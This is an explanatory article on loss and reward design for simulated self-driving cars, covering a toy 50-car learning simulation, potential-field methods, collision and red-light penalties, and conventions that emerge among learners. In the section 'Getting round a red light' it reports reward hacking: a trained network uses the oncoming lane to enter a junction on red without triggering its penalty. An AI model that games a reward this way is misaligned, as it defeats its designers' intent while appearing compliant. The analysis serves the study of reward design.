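Here $\nabla_\rho$ and $\nabla_u$ are the gradients with respect to the car's own next position and next velocity. Each learning step adjusts the weights so that the next velocity shifts opposite to $\vec g$, as far as the network allows. The factor of one half is there because the car changes speed steadily during a step, so one extra unit of final velocity moves it only half a unit further. The destination contributes a pull of strength 1 to $\vec g$. The $1/r^3$ repulsion, which punishes being near, contributes a push of $\tfrac{3}{2}\lambda/r^4$, and the closing term, which punishes approaching, contributes a push of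 $\lambda/r^3$. At a distance of 100 units, the closing term's push is 67 times as strong as the repulsion's, so the toy cars learn to avoid each other almost entirely from the closing term.

The gradient has a direction, so it also shows whether a neighbour is on the left or the right, which the network's inputs do not. Each car can sense where all the others are, but its network receives only four numbers: the current sums $\phi_{\alpha 1}$ and $\phi_{\alpha 2}$, the car's speed, and its speed relative to the direction of its destination. A toy car can therefore turn the correct way to avoid a neighbour only because it updates its weights at every step. If it stopped learning, it would turn the same way in any two situations that were mirror images.

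### Why the push has to fade with distance

A car has one destination but many neighbours. If cars are spread evenly over a plane, a thin ring at distance $r$ contains a number of cars proportional to $r$. When each car's push falls as $r^{-k}$, the whole ring pushes in proportion to $r^{1-k}$, and the total strength of all the pushes from beyond some distance $D$ is proportional to

$$\int_D^\infty r^{1-k}\,dr.$$

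The total push is finite only if $k$ is greater than 2. With $k = 3$, the cars between 2,000 and 4,000 units away push half as hard in total as those between 1,000 and 2,000, and each further doubling of the distance halves the push again, so the total converges. With $k = 2$, each doubling adds the same push, so the total grows without limit, though only logarithmically. Pushes from opposite sides partly cancel, but less so for a car at the edge of the traffic, which has nearly all its neighbours on one side.

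Andrejić and Vanchurin's condition is that gradients fall off at least as fast as $r^{-d}$ in $d$ dimensions. In two dimensions, a gradient of exactly $r^{-2}$ is the borderline case, which strictly speaking fails. They write that both avoidance terms fall off as $r^{-2}$, but in their printed equations the terms fall off as $r^{-3}$.

The difference matters for the closing term, whose main push comes from differentiating by velocity. That leaves the power of $r$ unchanged, so if the term fell as $r^{-2}$, its push would too, and distant traffic could eventually outweigh the destination. The printed equation doesn't have this problem. The repulsion would meet the condition in either version, because differentiating it by position makes it fall one power faster. With only 50 cars the sum is finite in any case, so the condition mainly matters for whether the same loss would still work with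 thousands.

### How close do the constants let the cars come?

The simulation uses $\lambda = 10^6$ and draws each car as a 260 by 140 unit rectangle. Andrejić and Vanchurin say they chose $\lambda$ by trial and error so that the cars' effective size, the distance at which avoiding other cars and reaching the destination matter about equally, would match their size on screen.

The equations give a smaller distance of 100 units, where the closing term's push equals the destination's pull ($10^6/r^3 = 1$). The repulsion alone would match the pull only at 35 units. The cars' centres are 260 units apart when they touch nose to nose and 140 when they touch side by side, so at 100 units their rectangles overlap whichever way the cars are facing.

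The push is only 6% of the pull when the centres are 260 units apart, and 36% when they are 140 apart. With one neighbour, the velocity that minimises the loss therefore points at most 3 degrees away from the destination at 260 units and at most 21 degrees away at 140. $\lambda$ would have to be about 18 times as large for the push to equal the pull at 260 units.

All this assumes that the loss measures distance in the same units as the drawing, which the paper implies but never states. The printed exponent could also differ from the one in the code. If the closing term fell as $r^{-2}$, as the text says, the same $\lambda$ would give an effective size of 1,000 units, which doesn't match the drawing either. In any case, nobody could safely reuse the value $10^6$ for another vehicle without retuning it.

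Tuning $\lambda$ by eye has other limits. The push depends on the distance between the cars' centres and not on their shape, so no single value of $\lambda$ suits both cars nose to nose and cars side by side. The effective size grows only with the cube root of $\lambda$, so making $\lambda$ ten times as large roughly doubles it. The loss also doesn't register collisions. Two cars whose centres are 80 units apart overlap heavily, but this adds only about 2 to each car's loss, and both keep driving.

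Most people nevertheless design reward functions by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied eight sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. All eight research groups that described how they designed their reward had tuned it by trial and error.

### One step or a whole journey

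The toy loss covers a single time step. This makes learning simple, because the car can calculate the exact gradient at every step and never needs to crash to learn. But the loss does not penalize delay beyond the current step.

This loss function could leave two cars stuck on a narrow road. Suppose the toy cars could stop and reverse, and two of them met exactly head-on with no room to pass. As the gap closed, the speed that minimised each car's loss would fall, reaching zero when their centres were about 100 units apart. From there, moving forwards or backwards would raise either car's own loss, so both would stay still at every later step.

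A reward summed over the whole journey can fix this. A car that stands still forever never receives the reward for arriving, so backing up for five seconds first can increase its total reward. The reward still doesn't determine which of the two cars should back up.

Chen and colleagues criticise one-step rules as short-sighted and set up their problem over the whole journey. A robot should minimise its expected time to the goal, and its centre must never come closer to the other robot's than the sum of their radii. The second condition is a hard constraint, which no saving of time can justify breaking. They found this problem too difficult to solve directly, so they turned it into a reward that their robots could learn from:

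| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| $d_{\min}$ is negative | −0.25 |
| $d_{\min}$ is at least 0 but below 0.2 | $-0.1 - d_{\min}/2$ |
| Neither, and the robot is at its goal | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

Here $d_{\min}$ is the smallest gap in metres between the two robots' edges during the next second, assuming the other robot keeps its velocity. A negative gap means a collision. Later rewards count for less, so arriving sooner is worth more without a separate time penalty.

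The second row looks like a misprint. As written, the penalty rises with the gap, from 0.1 at a gap of 0 to almost 0.2 at a gap of almost 0.2 metres. With a plus sign, it would fall steadily to zero at 0.2 metres, which was presumably the intention.

The robots learned to pass each other with a gap of almost exactly 0.2 metres, the distance at which the penalty stops. In random encounters between two robots, the smallest gap averaged 0.199 metres. In one test case, the gap shrank from 0.4 metres early in training to 0.2, because extra room lengthened the path and brought no reward. The threshold a designer picks for near misses therefore determines the gap that the vehicles will leave, at least when they meet copies of themselves.

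This reward replaces the ban on collisions with a penalty equal to a quarter of the reward for arriving immediately. This is the usual compromise, because a vehicle can obey a hard constraint only if it always has a movement available that satisfies it whatever the others decide, which is difficult to guarantee. A common alternative is to train with penalties and then check the result, as PlusAI does for its trucks.

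Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested such a check in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. They trained a network by self-play with a reward that covered only goals, collisions and leaving the road. They combined it with a rule-based planner that considers 15 simple manoeuvres and discards any predicted to cause a collision. The network takes over only when all 15 fail, and even then the system simulates its eight most probable actions for one second and picks the best. In 1,000 busy scenes among rule-following cars, the network alone caused a collision in 4.0% and the combination in 0.8%. The share of scenes in which the car reached its goal fell only from 80.2% to 76.7%. Both checks use the constant-velocity estimate, so they are far from guaranteeing that the car will avoid a collision.

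### Whose losses count?

Each toy car minimises only its own loss, although the push between two cars appears in both of their losses. When A moves away from B, B's loss also falls, but A's learning rule leaves out that benefit. If each car minimised the sum of everyone's losses, every push would count double, and its effective size would grow from 100 to about 126 units. Independent learners therefore keep less distance than is best for the group, even when their loss functions are identical.

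Chen and colleagues saw a stronger form of this in their robots, which often drove straight at their goals and left the other robot to give way. To fix this, they made each robot partly responsible for the other's delay, a change they call crucial. Training subtracted 0.1 from a robot's score if it lost less than one second on its way to the goal while the other lost more than two.

The rule works only in a simulator, which has access to both robots' goals and arrival times. A toy car that learns while driving can't calculate how much it has delayed another car, because it has no access to that car's goal. At most, it could penalise itself for making other cars brake, since it can sense braking.

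Designers also have to decide whether to penalize a car for a collision that was someone else's fault. Distelzweig and colleagues count only at-fault collisions when they score a planner, and under their rules a stationary car is never at fault. That is reasonable for scoring, but as a training reward it would give a car no penalty for a collision caused by stopping dead in front of another car. In the Tartu simulation, Sisask and colleagues penalize both cars for every collision, whoever caused it, which gives each car a reason to avoid collisions that other cars' mistakes would cause.

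### The rewards in the Tartu simulation

Sisask and colleagues built on Gigaflow's reward function and published every term. A time step is 0.1 seconds, $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second, and $\theta$ is the angle between the car and its lane in radians. The distance in metres between the car and its target line is $d$, and that line lies up to 0.3 metres to either side of the lane's centre.

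| What the car does | Reward | Range of $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches its next waypoint, to within 1 to 3 m | $+0.25$ | – |
| Hits another vehicle | $-C(1 + 0.1v)$ | 0 to 1 |
| Hits the edge of the road | $-C(1 + 0.1v)$ | 0 to 1 |
| Crosses the line at a red light | $-C$ | 0 to 1 |
| Brakes, accelerates or corners at over 3 m/s² | $-C$ per step | 0 to 0.01 |
| Follows its preferred line (when within 60° of the lane's direction) | $C(0.05\,e^{0.5-d} - d)$ per step | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
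| Points along its lane | $C\,[\min(\cos\theta, 0) + 0.0025(1 - 2\lvert\theta\rvert/\pi)]$ per step | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Drives at 2.5 m/s or more | $+0.00025\max(\cos\theta, 0)$ per step | – |

The collision penalty rises with speed. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts such penalties with fixed ones like that of Chen and colleagues, and points out that neither kind rewards a car for keeping the risk low. Nothing in the Tartu list does so either. A car that passes five centimetres from a cyclist receives the same reward as one that leaves a metre and a half, unless it has to swerve or leave its preferred line.

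The simulator randomly draws each car's coefficients, which set how much each outcome weighs in its reward. For a car with a collision coefficient of 1, hitting something at 10 m/s subtracts 2 from the reward, as much as reaching eight waypoints adds. If the coefficient is 0.1, the same crash subtracts 0.2, less than reaching one waypoint adds.

Some combinations of coefficients give a car a lower loss for crashing than for braking to a stop. Full braking, at 4 m/s², exceeds the comfort limit. Stopping from 10 m/s at that rate takes 25 steps, which adds 0.25 to the loss of a car with the highest comfort coefficient. If that car's collision coefficient is 0.1, its loss is lower if it doesn't brake at all.

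The reward a car loses by crashing also jumps when its collision coefficient reaches 0.5. Cars at or above that value stop earning rewards after a crash, as if the drive had ended, while those below it carry on and collect their next waypoint.

Sisask and colleagues recorded which cars crashed during the last tenth of one training run. Of the collisions, 49% involved a car with a collision coefficient below 0.1, whereas only about 19% of pairs would include such a car if cars met at random. The effect was greater for pairs in which both cars had a coefficient that low, which made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of the collisions.

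If the 49% includes those 8%, a pair with one careless car collided 3.6 times as often as a pair with none. The true factor may be lower, because careless cars stay on the road after a crash and can crash again. The team also found that when one car had a low coefficient, the other car's coefficient made little difference. They suggest that one driver has a limited ability to avoid a collision unless the other driver also tries to avoid it.

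The result doesn't apply directly to Gigaflow, where the penalty for a collision at speed $v$ is $\alpha + 0.1v$, with a random coefficient $\alpha$ between 0 and 3. The speed term applies to every car, so even a car with $\alpha = 0$ gets a penalty of 1 for a crash at 10 m/s, which is as large as its reward for reaching a waypoint.

### Getting round a red light

A car in the Tartu simulation loses up to 1 in reward for crossing the stop line on a red light. The simulator draws that line only across the lane that enters the junction. When Sisask and colleagues tested their trained network in CARLA, it sometimes used the oncoming lane to drive around the line and enter the junction on red without breaking the rule it was trained on. This is reward hacking, which means collecting a reward or escaping a penalty in a way that defeats its purpose.

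They examined 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this trick. Most of the others arose because CARLA and the training penalty define a violation differently. CARLA counts one if the light turns red before the car has fully entered the junction, even if the car crossed the line earlier, whereas the training penalty applies only if the car is on the line when the light is red.

The list penalises driving against a lane's direction, but even at the highest coefficient the penalty is only about 0.025 per step. A two-second detour into the oncoming lane therefore adds up to about 0.5, half the penalty for crossing the line.

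It is unclear why Gigaflow hardly ever ran red lights in the same tests. Sisask and colleagues say that, as far as they know, it modelled the lights and the penalty in much the same way. The size of its penalties doesn't explain the difference. At 10 m/s, a Gigaflow car is penalised at most 0.275 per second for driving against the traffic, compared with 0.25 in Tartu, but its reward for reaching a waypoint is four times as large, so its penalties are smaller relative to that reward. Gigaflow's network is about ten times as large and learned from about 9,500 years of driving, compared with 57 for the Tartu network that committed these violations. Nobody has tested whether these differences are the reason.

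*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains this kind of failure in general terms. A designer picks a reward that leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, but the same reward can lead to bad behaviour in situations they didn't think of. Whoever drew the stop line, for example, presumably assumed that cars would stay in their lane. The paper suggests treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the original situations, and acting cautiously elsewhere.

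The Tartu team proposes the obvious fix, which is another penalty for being inside the junction on red. Other rules are harder to write down. The team has no general method for deciding whether a car gave way at a stop line, so its reward leaves out stop lines, and the trained cars usually stopped at them only if another vehicle was coming. One way around this is to reward driving that resembles human driving. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human traffic to score how human-like each movement is, and adds that score to the reward. *SPACeR* argues that cars which only maximise a hand-written reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

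Summing rewards over time can also encourage cars to run red lights, because later rewards count for less and waiting therefore lowers the total. In Gigaflow, each 0.3-second step reduces the value of all later rewards by 0.1%. For a car with four goals ahead, each worth 1, a ten-second wait lowers the total by up to 0.13 and a one-minute wait by up to 0.73. The penalty for running the light is a random number between 0 and 1, so many cars that would wait ten seconds would get more reward by running the light if the wait were a minute.

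Such rewards can favour running a long red light over waiting, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their impatient nature. They limited red lights to ten seconds in training so that cars with a high penalty for running one would have no reason to learn to do it. They also gave every moving car a tiny penalty at each step, which slightly favours waiting. In the benchmark tests, the trained cars waited at much longer lights, even though the reward would sometimes have favoured running them. This worked because training had included no long red lights, so the network had never learned that running one could increase its reward.

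### What if a collision costs too little or too much?

The collision penalty determines how much risk a car should accept to save time. In Gigaflow, entering a junction now instead of five seconds later increases the value of a goal reward by about 0.017. For a car with the highest collision coefficient, the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is 4. On these figures alone, that car gains by going now if the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 240, and a car with a coefficient of zero gains if the chance is below about 1 in 60.

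No one would accept such odds at a real junction. The trained cars crash far less often than this, probably because braking slightly earlier removes most of the risk and has almost no downside, so they rarely face the choice. But when they do, the reward favours taking a risk that a sensible person wouldn't.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested the effect of the collision penalty directly. They trained one network to follow whatever coefficients it receives as inputs, as in Gigaflow, and then changed one coefficient at a time while it drove among rule-following cars. Cutting the collision coefficient from 3 to 0.3 raised the rate of at-fault collisions from 3.7% to 4.9%. One reason for such a small effect from a tenfold cut is that they use Gigaflow's formula, which adds a separate speed term to the crash penalty. At the network's average speed of 9 m/s, the total penalty for a crash fell only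 from 3.9 to 1.2.

Removing a small penalty for near misses while leaving the collision penalty unchanged gave almost the same result. The near-miss penalty applied whenever the car was within three seconds of hitting the vehicle ahead. Without it, collisions rose by 1.1 percentage points and the car drove 0.74 m/s faster on average. The differences in collisions amount to 11 or 12 scenes out of 1,000, so their exact size is uncertain. Still, they suggest that a mild penalty for getting into danger can reduce collisions as much as a heavy one for crashing. The car also incurs the near-miss penalty far more often during training, which gives it more to learn from.

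A loss function can also make a car too cautious. The same network's "cautious" setting keeps the collision penalty of the "normal" setting but halves the speed limit and starts the near-miss penalty at eight seconds instead of three. The cautious car had no fewer collisions than the normal one. At one junction, it waited at the entrance for the whole clip to let the crossing traffic pass, whereas the human driver in the original recording drove straight across. At another, it reversed to make room for an aggressive car turning across its path.

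Cautious cars also made driving harder for the cars around them. Distelzweig and colleagues put their rule-based planner, which can't change lanes, among cars driven by the network. When the surrounding cars were aggressive, the planner reached its goal in 21.3% of the busy scenes and caused a collision in 3.4%. When they were cautious, it reached its goal in 8.7% and caused a collision in 6.9%.

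## What happens when many cars learn at the same time?

In the simulation by Andrejić and Vanchurin, 50 untrained cars start at rest at random points on an open square, each with a random heading and a random destination. When a car arrives, it immediately gets a new destination. At every time step, each car reduces its measurements to four numbers and runs its network on them twice, first to update the weights and then to get its velocity.

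The four numbers are invariants, meaning they stay the same if the whole scene shifts or rotates, or if two of the other cars swap places. A car therefore doesn't have to relearn the same encounter in each part of the square, which keeps the network small. Each of its four inputs and 24 internal neurons connects to all 24 internal neurons and both outputs, which makes 28 × 26 = 728 weights. Another 26 adjustable offsets bring the total to 754 parameters. Gigaflow's network is about 8,000 times as large.

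### What the fifty cars learned

The cars' average loss fell exponentially with a time constant of about 100 steps, so the gap between the loss and the level where it settled shrank by roughly 63% every 100 steps. According to Andrejić and Vanchurin, the cars had learned their basic behaviour within the first 1,000 steps. After that, the average loss fluctuated with no visible trend.

A car with no others nearby drives straight to its destination. When two cars meet, each steers to one side and slows down slightly. After its first close encounter, a car settles on the left or the right and tries to use the same side in later encounters. Two cars with the same habit pass each other smoothly. If their habits differ, one slows down and goes behind the other. Three cars whose paths cross circle each other, as if on a roundabout, until they can all leave. The paper reports that the cars always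 reached their destinations and could quickly relearn which side to use.

The left or right habit is probably a side effect of the four inputs, which indicate that another car is close but not which side it is on. In an encounter that is almost head-on, the gradient turns the car slightly to one side, and the adjusted weights store that turn. When the inputs are next similar, the network produces the same turn, whichever side the other car is on. Further learning steps can correct the turn during the encounter, but they start from the stored habit.

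The fast fall in the loss is weak evidence that the cars learned to avoid each other. At its best speed of 0.56 units per step, a car travels about a fifth of its own length in 100 steps and just over two car lengths in 1,000. Unless the square was very crowded, most cars had met few others by then, so most of the early improvement probably came from learning to drive towards the destination.

Andrejić and Vanchurin write that the cars drive very well without colliding, but they don't report how many collisions occurred. Their evidence is an animation, pictures of four selected situations and the average loss, which barely rises when two cars overlap. They don't compare the cars with a baseline such as a fixed avoidance rule or a network that has stopped learning. The simulation also leaves out sensor errors and realistic vehicle dynamics. They don't report how many cars ended up on each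 side, so it is unclear whether all 50 cars ever followed the same rule.

### An old method with known faults

The toy cars' loss closely resembles a method that roboticists had used since the mid-1980s. Apart from corrections of a few percent, the part of a car's loss that depends on its next velocity $\vec u$ is

$$-\,\vec u\cdot\vec F + \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-|\vec u|^2}}, \qquad \vec F = \hat e + \lambda\sum_{\beta}\frac{\hat r_\beta}{r_\beta^3}.$$

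Here $\hat e$ is an arrow of length 1 pointing to the destination, $r_\beta$ is the distance to car $\beta$, and $\hat r_\beta$ is an arrow of length 1 pointing away from that car. At any speed, the loss is smallest when the car drives in the direction of $\vec F$, the sum of a constant pull towards the destination and a push away from each neighbour. Roboticists call such a sum an artificial potential field. Their robots calculate and follow it directly, whereas a toy car's network learns to follow it.

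Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, tested the method on CARMEL, a 125 kg robot with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. Their version had the same constant pull, and its pushes weakened with the square of the distance. They switched off the robot's sensors and entered the obstacles into its map by hand, so that sensor noise couldn't cause problems. They found four faults, which they considered inherent to the method: the robot can get trapped in dead ends, fail to pass between close obstacles, oscillate beside an obstacle, and oscillate even more in a narrow corridor.

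A trap forms where the pull and the pushes cancel out, for example inside a U-shaped obstacle. The toy loss also has traps, including one 100 units short of any car that blocks the direct way. But each trap soon moves away with the cars that cause it, because the square has no walls or parked cars and a toy car can't stop. The circling of three cars may be a short-lived trap of this kind. Traps among parked cars would last, and a car would need another way out. Koren and Borenstein gave their robot a separate route planner that took over when it got stuck.

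The problem with gaps depends on $\lambda$, the constant that sets the strength of the push. Suppose two cars are parked side by side and a toy car heads for the middle of the gap. When each parked car is a distance $x$ ahead and $w$ to the side, together they push the toy car back with a strength of

$$\frac{2\lambda x}{(x^2+w^2)^2}.$$

This is largest at $x = w/\sqrt3$, where it equals about $0.65\,\lambda/w^3$. The car gets through only if this maximum is less than the pull, which has a strength of 1. With $\lambda = 10^6$, it gets through if the parked cars' centres are more than 173 units apart. But all three cars are 140 units wide, so the toy car fits only if the centres are at least 280 units apart. It would therefore drive into every gap that is wide enough and also into many that are too narrow.

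If $\lambda$ were about 18 times as large, the push would match the pull when two cars touch nose to nose, but the car would also turn back from any gap with less than 450 units between the centres. A spacing of 450 units leaves 310 units of free road, more than twice the car's width. A $\lambda$ of about 4.2 million would get the gap right but would still be too weak for cars that meet nose to nose.

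Koren and Borenstein also worked out when a robot travelling beside an obstacle starts to oscillate. It stays stable if

$$N\,V\,(\tau + T) < 1,$$

where $V$ is its speed, $\tau$ is the delay in its steering, $T$ is the time between updates, and $N$ is how sharply the desired direction changes, in radians, for each unit of distance the robot drifts sideways. If the robot travels too far before its steering responds, it overshoots, then overshoots again on the way back. CARMEL's total delay was 0.365 seconds. In a wide corridor, the robot adjusted smoothly when one wall suddenly jutted out. In a narrow one, the same disturbance set off swings that ended in a collision.

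The same condition applies to three toy cars abreast, with their centres 200 units apart. If 260 units represent a 4.5-metre car, this spacing is 3.5 metres, about the width of a traffic lane. For the middle car, $N = 6\lambda/r^4$, or 0.00375 radians per unit, so it is stable if it travels less than 267 units (4.6 metres) before its steering responds. A toy car is well within this limit because it responds fully within one step, during which it moves less than one unit. A real car with CARMEL's delay would travel 3.7 metres at 10 m/s, which is within the limit, but 5.5 metres at 15 m/s would exceed it. With $\lambda$ 18 times as large, the limit would shrink to 26 centimetres, and the car would oscillate at almost any useful speed.

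The toy simulation therefore hides this fault. To match it, a real car driving at 10 m/s would have to update its decision and respond fully about a thousand times a second. Koren and Borenstein complained in 1991 that researchers overlooked the oscillations because they worked in simulation or with slow robots. Koren and Borenstein themselves abandoned potential fields. Training on a reward summed over a whole journey penalizes getting stuck, and it can in principle discourage oscillations too, because they delay arrival.

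### The passing game

Game theory offers a simple description of the cars' left and right habits. In *Flow improvement caused by agents who ignore traffic rules*, Baek, Minnhagen and colleagues (2009) consider two people heading straight for each other. Each steps to their own left or right, and they get past each other only if both step left or both step right. Both receive the payoff in the table.

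| | B goes left | B goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes left** | 1 | 0 |
| **A goes right** | 0 | 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. This game has three equilibria: everyone goes left, everyone goes right, or everyone tosses a coin. The coin toss is an equilibrium because either side works half the time against someone who chooses at random.

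The two fixed rules are stable, but the coin toss isn't. Let $Q$ be the share of a population that goes right. Someone who goes right succeeds with probability $Q$, and someone who goes left succeeds with probability $1-Q$, so the average success rate is $Q^2 + (1-Q)^2$. If each habit spreads in proportion to how far its success exceeds the average, then

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = Q\left(Q - \left[Q^2 + (1-Q)^2\right]\right) = Q(1-Q)(2Q-1).$$

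This is zero when $Q$ is 0, ½ or 1. Just above ½ it is positive, so the share of cars going right keeps growing, and just below ½ that share keeps shrinking. If 26 out of 50 cars go right, going right works about 52% of the time and going left about 48%. That small advantage leads more cars to go right, which increases the advantage.

The equation describes a population in which people copy whatever works, but the toy cars don't copy each other. Two toy cars with different habits also get past each other eventually, and their one-step loss doesn't measure the delay. The pressure towards a common rule is therefore weaker than in the game, so the 50 cars could stay divided for a long time.

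Baek and colleagues also simulated people sharing a crowded road instead of meeting at random. Half the walkers went up a grid and half went down, stepping aside when someone blocked their way. Some always tried the right first, the others chose at random, and none of them learned. Above a certain density, nearly every run ended in a complete jam, and larger roads jammed at lower densities. The road could carry denser traffic when everyone followed the keep-right rule than when nobody did, but it could carry the densest traffic when a minority chose at random. On a road 100 cells wide and 400 long, traffic could get denser before jamming with 60% rule-followers than with 90%. When nearly everyone kept right, walkers crossing to their own side formed long trains in the middle of the road, which could start a jam. Walkers who chose at random broke up these trains. Cars can't sidestep like this,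 but a good rule for two of them may still not be the best one for thousands.

### Learners that chase each other

Learning can also prevent two cars from agreeing. Suppose A and B meet on the same road every day. On Monday A goes left and B goes right, and they block each other. Each car learns that the other side would have worked, so on Tuesday A goes right and B goes left, and they block each other again. If both keep learning this way, they never get past each other.

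The two cars would have avoided each other on Tuesday if only one of them had learned. They would also avoid each other eventually if each switched sides with a probability of one half. There would then be a one-half chance each day that exactly one car switched, so they would need two more days on average.

This is the basic difficulty of independent learning, which researchers call non-stationarity. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as an equation for the probability that action $a_i$ takes vehicle $i$ from state $s$ to state $s'$:

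$$P_i^t(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j^t(a_j \mid s).$$

$a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other vehicles. The physics, $P$, never changes, but the other controllers $\pi_j^t$ change as they learn, so the same action in the same situation leads to different results over time. If B goes right 90% of the time, going right works for A 90% of the time. If B then relearns and goes right only 20% of the time, A's success rate when going right falls to 20%, although neither A nor the road has changed.

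This breaks the convergence guarantees of ordinary reinforcement learning, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out.

When many cars learn at the same time, each must adapt to others whose controllers keep changing. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) calls this the moving target problem and notes that it gets worse the less the learners know about each other's controllers. Old experience also becomes misleading, because it comes from encounters with controllers that have since changed.

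### When do the learners settle down?

Mathematicians can only guarantee that independent learners will settle in games with a special structure. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) names two main examples. One is a contest between two players in which one's gain is always the other's loss, which doesn't describe traffic. The other is a potential game, in which a single function captures every player's incentives. When one player changes its behaviour, this function changes by the same amount as that player's loss.

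The toy cars play a potential game at each time step, because every pair of cars adds the same amount to both cars' losses. The shared function is

$$\Phi = \sum_\alpha \phi_{\alpha 0} + \sum_{\text{pairs}} \frac{\lambda(1+c)}{r^3},$$

where $\phi_{\alpha 0}$ is car $\alpha$'s destination term, and $r$ and $c$ are the distance and closing speed of each pair. When all 50 cars take a small step down their own losses, together they take a step down $\Phi$, although none of them calculates it. This may be why they settle so quickly.

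It doesn't guarantee good driving. A and B also play a potential game on their road, but they never agree because they jump from one side to the other instead of moving in small steps. The toy cars' $\Phi$ covers only one time step. A guarantee for whole journeys needs a function that accounts for how each decision changes later situations, which is a much stricter requirement.

Outside these special cases, researchers have to run experiments. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated 22 drivers who each pick one of two routes to the same place every day. The average trip takes 53.1 seconds if everyone takes the short route and 65.9 seconds if everyone takes the long one. In either case, nobody can save time by switching alone. The cars choose only a route, and a traffic simulator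 does the driving, so the experiment tests simultaneous learning without the difficulties of steering.

When the team replaced one human driver with a learning car, every algorithm found the right route. They then replaced ten drivers, starting with everyone on the short route. Each learning car only had to do what the human it replaced had done, but after about 8,000 simulated days, or 22 years, five of the seven algorithms were still choosing almost at random. Trips averaged 67 to 72 seconds, longer than if everyone had taken the long route. Only independent PPO and MAPPO, a version of PPO with a centralised critic, found the solution, with average trips of 57.4 and 54.0 seconds. Some algorithms began to fail with as few as three to five learning cars.

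Three of the five algorithms that failed also used central training, so it didn't decide the outcome. A more likely factor is that the failed algorithms normally reuse records from much earlier in training, while the two that succeeded learn only from recent trips. Psarou and colleagues give this as a reason for two of the failures, but they didn't test it separately.

Results were worse when human drivers could also adapt. Each human had a 10% chance of switching routes, and the two successful algorithms moved traffic towards the long route, with trips averaging more than 70 seconds. In *URB*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) extended this work to a benchmark with 29 real road networks and found that the learning algorithms they tested rarely did better than human drivers.

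Crowding also matters. Yamaguchi trained between 2 and 288 agents to reach a single goal on square grids of different sizes. On small, sparse grids, learning was stable and the agents usually all arrived. With more agents or larger grids, they succeeded only intermittently during training, and in the most crowded cases they almost never did. But an episode counted as a success only if every agent arrived. If each of 288 agents had a 99% chance of arriving, independently of the others, all of them would arrive in about 5% of episodes. This strict measure may partly explain the drop in success. The agents also shared one network, with a label to tell them apart, so they weren't learning independently in the strict sense.

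*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 tutorial, says that independent learning often works surprisingly well when the learners are similar, share their weights and receive frequent rewards. The toy cars meet two of these conditions, since they have identical designs and a loss at every step. Cars from competing companies might meet none of them.

### How rules of the road emerge

Separate learners can develop a convention without anyone planning it. The clearest evidence comes from a game unrelated to driving. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) gave each of 24 agents its own network, trained only on that agent's experience. The agents ate berries of several colours and could replant unripe ones in a different colour. Berries ripened faster when more of them had the same colour, so the agents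 all did best if they agreed on one. But each agent earned twice as much from its favourite colour, and the favourites differed.

The agents nevertheless settled on common colours, sometimes switched from one to another, and worked against their own favourite when that helped the group coordinate. They did this by trial and error, without planning ahead or reasoning about each other. However, an agent that planted a berry took on its colour, so the others could see which colour it had last supported. Cars lack this advantage, because other cars can't see whether a car prefers left or right until it starts to turn.

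In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) looked for conventions in simulated traffic. Their cars earned 1 for arriving and lost 1 for a collision, with smaller penalties for jerky driving and slow progress. The reward had no terms for lanes or traffic lights. Each car sensed its surroundings with a simulated laser scanner, which the researchers made less reliable by randomly deleting some of its beams.

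Eight cars at a junction formed two lanes and kept to the right, while few cars moved as if on a roundabout. Cars also followed lanes more consistently when their scanners lost 25% or 50% of their beams, but they no longer learned well when 75% were lost. A car with poor sensing has more reason to rely on others being in predictable places. The cars also ran fewer red lights when traffic was denser or their scanners were worse, even though they sensed traffic lights only as numbers with no stated meaning.

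Right of way emerged less completely. Pal and colleagues counted a violation whenever a car reached a junction after another car but left first. By the end of training, the cars respected this order about 85% of the time. That may be enough for smooth traffic, but a driver who relied on the rule would be wrong about one time in seven.

All the cars in this study used the same network, which was trained with a centralised critic to maximise the cars' total reward. This setup makes agreement much easier. If a shared network learns to keep right, every car keeps right, so no group of cars can settle on keeping left. The study therefore shows which rules are useful in traffic, but not whether separate learners would agree on them.

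Cars may also learn what a rule is for without learning to follow it exactly. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 stop-sign violations by cars whose reward didn't include stop signs. In 62%, the car had nobody to yield to. In another 24%, the car stopped for someone, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Most of these violations would be harmless among similar cars, but the dangerous ones show that the cars hadn't fully learned to yield.

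Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022), in *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, trained cars with separate networks, which is closer to the situation of the 50 toy cars. Two to four cars met at a junction or where lanes merged, and each learned from its own rewards. The researchers repeated the training several times, and the cars developed different "driving cultures", crossing the junction in different orders in different runs. The rewards did not favour any particular car, so chance differences in training probably decided which went first.

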